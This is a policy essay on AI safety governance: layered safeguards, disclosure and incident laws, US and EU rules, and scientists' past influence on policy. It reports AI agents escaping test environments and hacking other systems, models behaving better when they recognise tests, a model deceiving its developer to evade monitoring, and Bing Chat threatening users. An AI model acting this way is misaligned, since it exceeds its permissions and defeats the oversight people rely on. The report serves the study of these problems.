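David Robinson wants AI companies to fundamentally change how they work. He left OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, according to Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026). He explained his departure in The Atlantic in October 2026. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". Robinson argues that this approach no longer works because failures become more dangerous as models become more capable, and he cites OpenAI's failure to stop its AI going rogue during testing.

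Robinson wants layers of backup safeguards and slow planning, as in nuclear power or aviation, rather than better people; he describes his former colleagues as smart and hard-working. The aim is that an inevitable human error "does not open a door to disaster", as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* quotes him. He writes that AI companies don't know how to do this, "but other people do", so his essay is partly an appeal to engineers who have never worked on AI.

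OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. The same week, it shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests. This is good evidence that a failed test can stop a release at OpenAI. But the incidents that worried Robinson happened during testing, so blocking a release would come too late to prevent them.

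#### What carries over from nuclear power

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Those about domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic, and they recommend setting limits on risk in advance, making developers show that they are within those limits, and learning from near misses as well as accidents. Engineers can start learning from near misses without a new law. For example, if a firewall blocks an agent's attempt to reach the internet, the team can investigate as if the agent had got through.

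A nuclear operator also has to make a safety case before building a plant. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly suggests a risk assessment before a company starts a large AI training run. This would fit Robinson's complaint better than a check before release.

Layering safeguards works for AI only if the safeguards fail independently. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 times, and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in a million times. But if all three rely on the same AI model to recognise danger, a danger that the model misses can get past all of them, and they could fail together almost once in 100 times. An engineer therefore gains more by adding a different kind of safeguard, such as cutting the network connection, than by adding another AI monitor.

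Other practices are harder to apply to AI. Companies replace their models within months, while a reactor design may stay in use for decades, so there is less time to learn from each model. Unlike a reactor, a model can be copied onto a memory stick. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and Robinson himself warns that models are getting better at recognising tests. Nuclear engineers know what a safe reactor does, but he says that the AI industry can't yet define what it means for a model to be aligned with human values.

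Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies could also copy the way the nuclear industry regulated itself, since one company's accident would damage them all. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares lessons between them. But those operators mostly had regional monopolies and lost little by helping one another, and a government regulator backed the institute. AI companies compete for the same customers, so those that planned slowly would face the competitive pressure that *Pacing the Frontier* describes.

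### Do professional codes and standards have any force?

Under the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code of ethics, computing professionals must report signs of risks that might cause harm. If their leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'", with the caveat that careless reports can also do harm. Engineers should take "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If they can't reliably predict a system's risks, they should keep reassessing it or not deploy it, a rule that, read literally, would cover every frontier model.

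The code is hard to enforce. ACM's procedure covers only its own members and begins when someone complains. According to SIGCHI, ACM's group for human-computer interaction, penalties can include a ban from ACM's volunteer posts. An engineer can ignore the code, or leave ACM, and carry on working, because most places don't require a licence to write software. American licensing boards offered an exam for professional software engineers from 2013, but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it.

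The IEEE, the main professional body for electrical and electronic engineers, has a more specific standard on transparency, IEEE 7001, published in 2022. It covers robots and software such as medical diagnosis systems. Engineers rate a system from 0 to 5 separately for different groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For users, level 1 requires clear documentation. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it just did something, and at level 4, they can ask what it would do in a different situation. The scale is useful because sellers could otherwise define "transparent" however they liked. But a high rating doesn't show that the system is safe, or that its explanations improve anyone's decisions.

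IEEE 7001 is voluntary, but a customer can make it binding by writing a level into a contract. The hospital could refuse to buy a referral tool that falls below level 3 for users. Governments can also make standards mandatory. In England's National Health Service, both software suppliers and the organisations that use their products must keep a hazard log and produce a clinical safety case. An engineer there who insists on a safety case is asking the employer to follow the rules, which is much easier than appealing to a code of ethics.

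### When engineers refused together: Project Maven

Engineers can also pressure an employer by refusing as a group. In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department project that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. In April 2018 the New York Times reported that more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter arguing that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked the company to cancel the project and promise never to build warfare technology. Gizmodo reported in May that about a dozen had resigned.

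In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. Days later it published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. That month Bloomberg reported that nine engineers had refused to build an air gap, which Google needed to win sensitive military contracts, and that the company had postponed it.

The employees changed Google's policy, but they did not stop Project Maven. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work, and in 2024 won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. Google eventually built an air-gapped version of its cloud service. In April 2024 it fired 28 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, so refusing had become riskier.

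In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. That December the Defense Department chose Google's Gemini as the first model on a new AI platform for its staff. The pledge that employees had won lasted nearly seven years. Because it was only company policy, Google could drop it without anyone else's consent.

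## What are policymakers urged to do?

Google would have found it harder to ignore a law than to drop its own pledge. Scientists, campaigners and some of the companies therefore want legislators and officials to act. Their requests range from making companies publish safety plans to hiring people who can evaluate those plans.

### Disclosure and incident reports

A disclosure rule puts a company's safety promises on record, so outsiders can compare them with what the company does. The main document is a safety framework, in which the company lists the dangers it will test for, the results that would worry it, and what it would then do. The EU and California refer to these frameworks in their rules on frontier AI.

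*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best rival on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the problem alone doesn't explain the low scores. But the scores measure only what companies wrote down, and companies may be more or less careful in practice.

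The vague wording may matter more than the scores. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" about serious steps such as pausing development. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can presumably comply without pausing. Such a law penalises precise promises more than vague ones, unless legislators also set minimum requirements for the framework. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, included minimum requirements and an annual independent audit, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

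Incident reporting depends on what counts as an incident. Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, so a rule that covers only injury or serious damage might exclude the kind of near miss that engineers learn from. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state laws with a federal draft from June 2026. The draft did not require actual harm but, unlike the state laws, it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warns that such definitions can take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later a reportable incident still had no settled definition.

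### Power to test a model, and to stop it

Officials can also test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by agreement with the companies, so a company can refuse. One framework proposed for the United States would make testing before release compulsory and assign it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out in its comments on the framework that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

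The effect of such a rule depends on staffing. Suppose CAISI has three teams that each need a month per model, and companies submit 60 models a year. The teams can test 36 of them, and companies can release the other 24 untested without breaking the law.

The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act has placed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

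The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time against leading American companies. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

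The companies may have a good legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported that some lawyers think this covers the incidents. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the companies can reply that they never intended these tests to reach the real world. If that argument succeeds, the Commission could punish a company for what a released model does but not for an escape during testing, the stage that worried David Robinson when he left OpenAI.

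### Three American bills

The United States has no comparable federal law. Under President Trump, it has relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). One order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In October the White House created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). It has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The Institute for Law & AI argues that Congress should legislate instead of leaving officials to rely on legally questionable powers.

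Congress has been slow to pass AI laws. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). As of 4 December, members had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI, and none of them is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

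| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Who may block a model | The government, if the model is dangerous | The government, which must approve each advanced model before release | The Commerce Secretary, who could refuse a release or order an emergency halt |
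| Who is liable | No special rule reported | No special rule reported | The developer, for unintended actions its models take against third parties |

Supporters of independent verification hope for a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", as one put it in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But a developer who can choose its verifier may choose a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks whose products they rated paid them. Government evaluators wouldn't be paid by the developer, but the government has to find them, and people who spend years inside a company may come to share its views.

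The power to block a model also depends on when officials may use it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The bill's text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent that had hacked one company might not meet that test. The MONITOR Act would instead require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so delay or doubt at the regulator would hold up the release rather than let it through.

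The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would cover dangers that no tester thought of. The victim of an escaped agent might recover its losses without proving which precaution the developer neglected. A developer that expects to pay for such accidents has a reason to prevent them, at least when the damage is no more than it could pay.

The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for something close to this, but as an international effort, whereas the bill would bind only companies subject to American law. Most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. The emergency powers would apply almost immediately.

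None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, whereas the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have overridden many of them for three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the July version for still overriding state safeguards and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Democrats will control Congress from January, which should help all three proposals, but a Republican president would still have to sign any bill that passes.

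### Explanations for people affected by decisions

As well as frontier models, the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps decide who gets public benefits. Two of the Act's articles deal with explanations.

Article 13 requires the companies that supply these systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. The companies must also provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and how people should oversee it. Article 86 lets people ask the organisation using a system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies when the organisation's decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental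 rights. It doesn't cover critical infrastructure such as power grids, or cases where other EU law already provides such a right.

In the earlier loan example, Article 13 would make the software supplier explain the model to the bank, and Article 86 would make the bank explain the decision to the applicant. Neither article requires anyone to know which internal parts of the model computed the score.

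Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That year the EU amended the Act and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which kept its original date. But the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems don't apply until December 2027, so it is legally uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

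Until then, people can use the EU's older data protection law when a decision about them is fully automated. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to know how the system had used their data, and that handing over a complicated formula was not enough. It suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result.

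This kind of answer is useful, and a company can produce it by changing the data and rerunning the model. But a readable explanation can still mislead. A lender could fill in missing data in whichever way makes the Shapley values look better, or hide discrimination from the explanation tool with the trick that Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated. So if people have a right to an explanation, a regulator also needs to be able to test the model behind it.

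### Funding research and buying explainable systems

Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo by a fellow in one of the organisation's programmes, asks the US government to speed up interpretability in three ways:

- **Research:** make interpretability a priority in the national AI research plan, and pay for it through grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy the results.
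- **Agreements:** have agencies, AI companies and interpretability groups look for weaknesses in systems meant for high-stakes use, then study how to fix them.
- **Procurement:** prefer more interpretable systems when buying AI for high-stakes work.

The government soon endorsed something close to the first recommendation. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a research programme on interpretability, and for the next national research plan to make the subject a priority. The memo may have had little to do with this. As it notes, a 2019 federal research plan and a 2021 national security commission had already recommended investing in interpretability. The action plan is also only a statement of intent until Congress funds it.

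The second recommendation built on agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, though these mainly covered testing models rather than studying their internals.

The third seems to have had the least effect. The White House budget office's 2025 guidance encouraged agencies to get documentation from suppliers to help explain their systems, which is much weaker than preferring the supplier whose system people understand best. The memo suggests counting the risk of an opaque system as part of its cost, but acknowledges that a real preference would be difficult because nobody can yet rank systems by how interpretable they are.

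Suppose an agency can buy an opaque system for $10 million or a more readable one for $11 million, and a hidden fault in either would cost it $40 million. If the chance of a hidden fault is 5% in the opaque system and 2% in the readable one, the opaque system has an expected cost of $12 million and the readable one $11.8 million. If the opaque system's chance is 4% instead, its expected cost falls to $11.6 million and it becomes the cheaper one. Nobody can currently estimate these chances to within one percentage point. A rule to buy only explainable systems would avoid the calculation, but it would also rule out every large language model. The rule makes more sense for decisions such as bail and benefits, where simple readable models often work about as well.

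### Hiring people who understand the technology

Governments need officials who can use the powers described so far. The UK AI Security Institute is the best-known attempt to recruit them. When its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, started work in mid-2023, the department that housed it had one full-time frontier AI researcher. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by 2025.

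It did this partly by paying more than usual civil service salaries. Its 2025 job adverts offered between about £65,000 and £145,000, and more than half of the top figure was an allowance for technical skills. It also hired well-known people early, including Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which made it easier to attract others. Frontier AI companies can still pay several times as much, so the institute has to offer other benefits, such as early access to unreleased models and the chance to influence a government.

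Other governments have had more mixed results. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but that number includes lawyers and policy officials. In the United States, a hiring drive that began in late 2023 brought more than 200 AI specialists into the federal government by the following summer. The next administration cut several technology teams, then in December 2025 announced a programme to recruit about 1,000 mostly early-career technologists for two-year terms. Short terms can make it easier to recruit people from industry, but an evaluator who leaves after two years takes a lot of knowledge with them, quite possibly to a company the government is supposed to test.

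Legislators also need to understand AI themselves. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (September 2026) wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, and that he doubted everyone in Congress had done the same.

### Could early rules make things worse?

A common objection to regulation is that it protects the largest companies, which can most easily afford it. If audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year, they would take 10% of a company's revenue if it earned $50 million, but only 0.05% if it earned $10 billion. The objection has some force in AI because OpenAI itself called for licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

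The usual reply to worries about start-ups is to exempt smaller companies. Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced the July FRONTIER Act with Trahan, and his office stressed that the bill's heavier duties fell on companies with large research budgets. Under that version, a developer needed an annual audit only if it had revenue of at least $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A company that has spent $1 billion can probably afford an auditor, so these thresholds answer most of the worry about start-ups. But a cheaply trained model could be dangerous too, and its developer would not need an audit.

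Companies may also support weak laws to prevent stronger ones. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to New Vision, a spokesperson said the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Policymakers can therefore learn little from a company's support for regulation unless they know what the law would stop that company from doing.

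Another objection is that legislators may write immature methods into law. In 2024 a government might reasonably have required companies to monitor their models' visible reasoning. If it had, it would now be enforcing a check that the UK AI Security Institute has found to be weakening. The EU had a related problem when it passed its rules for high-risk systems before the technical standards for complying with them were ready. It then had to postpone the rules by at least 16 months.

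Supporters of the American bills answer that a law can set the aim and leave the methods to a regulator, who can update them. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "built to adapt as the technology changes". Leaving the methods to a regulator is better than listing approved tests in a statute, but it gives unelected officials a lot of discretion, which they will use well only if they understand the models.

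The objection is also much stronger against some duties than others. It supports Amodei's position that interpretability tests should not be compulsory yet. But a company doesn't need mature science to report that an agent has escaped, keep the logs and let an inspector read them.

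## Has engagement by scientists changed policy?

California requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Scientists advised the state on how to do this, but that alone doesn't show that they influenced the law. The evidence for influence is stronger when the law's wording matches the advice, when officials say they used it, and when similar places without the advice did something different. Scientists' earlier attempts to influence policy on nuclear weapons and genetic engineering had mixed results.

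### Nuclear weapons

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of the year he had learned that Germany had given up trying to build one, so he left. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience. Security officials told him not to explain his reasons to his colleagues. They tested the first bomb seven months after he left.

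Some of those who stayed tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to other countries first, in a desert or on a barren island. Within a week, four senior physicists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The general in charge of the project delayed the petition, and Truman probably never saw it.

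These scientists were experts and insiders, but other scientists with better access gave the opposite advice, and the army controlled the route to the president. They did better after the war, when they could speak in public. Groups that later formed the Federation of American Scientists campaigned against a bill that would have given the military a large say over atomic energy. In 1946 Congress set up a civilian commission instead.

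In 1957 Rotblat helped found the Pugwash conferences, private meetings where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. Six years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. One Pugwash idea clearly reached the negotiators. At a meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic stations that would detect underground tests and so reduce the need for foreign inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. But the two governments couldn't agree on how many inspections they would still need, so they left underground tests out of the treaty.

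Pugwash's best-documented contribution was therefore to a broader ban that nobody signed. The meetings may also have built trust that helped with the narrower ban, but many other things helped too, including parents' alarm about radioactive fallout in milk and both governments' fear after the Cuban missile crisis.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some worried that a bacterium carrying, say, genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, to draw up guidelines.

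About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how work could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier work would require better physical barriers and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. An NIH committee met immediately afterwards to start on the guidelines, which the agency issued in June 1976. The guidelines followed the same approach and prohibited some experiments.

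This is a much clearer case of influence than the test ban, because the scientists made a specific request to one agency and got what they asked for within two years. They also acted before anyone had been harmed. As evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than the scientists had feared, the NIH relaxed the rules, which was easier than amending a law. Critics complained that the biologists had kept control of the discussion and left out biological weapons and wider ethical questions.

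| | Nuclear weapons | Recombinant DNA | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owned the technology | Governments | Mainly universities and public institutes | Private companies |
| How many actors | One successful project in 1945; four nuclear states by 1963 | Many laboratories, but few major funders | A few leading companies, mostly American or Chinese, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model |
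| What made others comply | Treaties, backed by ways of detecting tests | The risk of losing a research grant | Laws in some places; elsewhere, voluntary promises |

AI resembles nuclear weapons in that a few rivals lead and each fears falling behind. But the rivals in AI are mostly companies, and a single government can regulate those that operate in its territory. AI also resembles early genetic engineering in that scientists have warned about their own field. The NIH could enforce its genetic engineering guidelines by withdrawing grants, but frontier AI companies don't depend on grants. Even in the 1970s, the guidelines didn't bind privately funded laboratories, and bills to extend them to industry failed in Congress.

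AI researchers held their own Asilomar conference in 2017, organized by the Future of Life Institute. Attendees endorsed 23 principles, including that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. California's legislature passed a resolution supporting the principles in 2018. Neither document was binding, and developers raced each other despite the principles.

### California: from a veto to a law

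California's legislators next tried a binding law, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the successor bill, a company would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut the model down completely before training it. The company would also have had to hire an independent auditor, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have overseen the rules.

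Leading scientists campaigned on both sides. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, opposed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it. After winning amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of where people used them. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He asked Li and two other academic leaders, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to advise the state.

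*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out in June 2025, after public comments on a draft. It took no position on any bill. It recommended that California "trust but verify", by making companies disclose more and giving outsiders the means to check what they disclosed. To show how little companies disclosed, the report cited an index of 14 leading developers, who scored on average 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models once in use. It also described how tobacco and oil companies had kept quiet about the dangers that their own research had found.

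#### What the legislators used

Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53. The version the Senate passed in May 2025 dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 8 July, three weeks after the experts' final report, he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

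The timing suggests that the experts influenced the law, and the wording is stronger evidence. In the findings at the start of the law, the legislators borrow whole phrases from the experts, such as "a robust and transparent evidence environment". The experts named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as key instruments for increasing transparency. In the text of the law published as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the matching sentence leaves out third-party evaluations.

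| What the experts recommended | The bill after committee changes, July 2025 | The law, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish their safety practices and test results | Included | Included, but only companies with revenue above $500 million must publish a full safety framework |
| Outsiders assess the risks independently | Annual audits from 2030 | No audits; companies disclose whether they used outside assessors |
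| Independent researchers who test models get legal protection | Left out | Left out |
| Companies must report incidents, and the public may | Included | Included |
| Whistleblower protection covers dangers as well as lawbreaking | All employees | Only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks |
| Officials can update who is covered | The attorney general may change the definition | A state department may only recommend changes |
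| Companies disclose where their data came from and how people use their models | Left out | Left out |

The July committee had added the audits because the experts had urged outside assessment, but delayed them until 2030 to give auditing firms time to develop. By September the bill no longer included them, according to the summary in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). The July bill would also have made companies publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally, whereas the law has them send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

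SB 53 also has far lower penalties than SB 1047. Its maximum is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a first offence that caused harm or put the public in imminent danger could have led to a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or up to $50 million for a model that took $500 million of computing power.

#### Who lobbied

The advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. The Senate's list of supporters also includes the Future of Life Institute, the University of California and several trade unions. The opponents were mainly business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Anthropic endorsed the bill in early September.

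The sponsors made good use of the scientists' report. In a letter supporting the bill, the Secure AI Project and its allies quoted the sentence from the report behind each provision. Scientists who want to influence a law may therefore need allies to do this tedious matching after their report comes out.

It is harder to establish why the audits disappeared. Business opposition is one plausible reason. But people commenting on the draft report had also warned that there were few competent auditors and no agreed standards, and those concerns alone could have led a legislator to drop the audits.

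#### Would it have happened anyway?

New York is a rough comparison. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 without commissioning a similar panel of experts. According to the Assembly committee, that bill also required safety protocols and incident reports, and it added annual audits. So California would quite possibly have adopted these basic duties without the experts, especially since SB 1047 had already included safety protocols and whistleblower protections.

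But the New York bill didn't require a transparency report for each released model, or an internal channel through which staff could report dangers. The committee notes that the California experts had recommended both. If the experts changed the text of the California bill, it was most likely by adding these provisions. They probably also made the bill easier to sign. Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on advice he had commissioned, particularly when one of the lead experts had opposed the previous bill.

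The July 2026 version of the federal FRONTIER Act defined a catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage figures as California's SB 53. Its drafters may well have copied them. If so, the experts had some influence on a federal bill too, though these particular figures came from the legislators.

### A bill that scientists couldn't save

Support from prominent scientists may not be enough to pass a law. In June 2022 the Canadian government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act to regulate "high-impact" AI systems. In 2023 Bengio and dozens of other researchers and business leaders signed a letter urging Parliament to adopt it, and in February 2024 he repeated the appeal to the parliamentary committee studying the bill. The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament.

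The scientists had good access, and the government already supported them. But ministers had left most of the important details to later regulations, and many civil society groups complained that nobody had consulted them. The committee was still working through the bill two and a half years after its introduction. California's legislators, by contrast, took about three months to turn the experts' final report into law. They had a narrower bill and specific recommendations, and their governor had publicly promised to act.

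### Can asking for evidence delay action?

Newsom demanded evidence before regulation. In a 2024 article, 17 researchers, including Li and Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, similarly argued that if policymakers want to adopt "highly committal" policies, the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. This caution is reasonable, since a badly aimed rule can do harm and may be hard to repeal.

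Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that waiting for evidence can prevent people from getting it. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong, so other developers couldn't learn from it. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and some give no warning, as when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on its tenth mission after nine successful ones.

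They also point out that industries have used calls for more research as a delaying tactic. They print three statements urging caution about regulation and invite readers to guess the subject of each. One is from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress against SB 1047. The three are hard to tell apart, but this is limited evidence of stalling, because people with honest doubts about a rule would write much the same thing.

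Their complaint about conflicts of interest is more specific. Five of the 17 researchers, including Li, had ties to AI companies that the 2024 article did not disclose. A later note acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. A legislator weighing a call for caution would want to know that some of the people making it had founded companies that the rules might affect, even though an undisclosed tie doesn't make their argument wrong.

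Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulation that would help governments find, study and debate AI's risks. They distinguish rules about process, such as keeping records and reporting incidents, from rules about substance, such as banning a kind of model. A government can ask companies what they know about a danger before it has proof that the danger is real.

The two sides disagree less on this point than their rhetoric suggests. A year after the article, Bommasani and his California colleagues recommended disclosure and incident reporting, partly to generate evidence. They also wrote that evidence should include forecasts and history as well as observed harm, since people can know that a nuclear weapon would be destructive without seeing one explode.

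They still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what companies may build. Casper and colleagues' argument supports SB 53 much better than it supports the ban on risky releases in SB 1047, because SB 53 requires disclosure, which helps to supply missing evidence. A ban requires a judgement that the danger is serious enough to act on now. That judgement is sometimes sound, as it arguably was for the biologists' pause in 1974, but the need for more evidence is not enough to justify a ban.

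### Evidence, synthesis and consensus

Policymakers who want to follow the science also need to know what scientists think. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, an October 2025 paper, divides the work into three steps:

1. **Generating evidence:** researchers run experiments, collect data and publish the results.
2. **Synthesising it:** a group reads the results, judges which are reliable and summarises them.
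3. **Forming consensus:** experts in the field work out what they agree on, and state where they still disagree.

Many teams have published experiments on whether reading a model's visible reasoning is a reliable safety check. A good review would collect them and describe the trend. For consensus, a large part of the field would have to endorse, through an open process, a statement on whether a regulator should accept the check on its own. A minister could act on that statement without having to choose between two eminent professors, as Newsom had to over SB 1047.

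Bommasani argues that AI has plenty of the first step and some of the second, but no established process for the third. He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to provide one. More than 16,000 people attended it in person in 2024, and it attracts researchers from most branches of the field. He thinks scientists would accept a process run there as legitimate, which would make it credible to policymakers.

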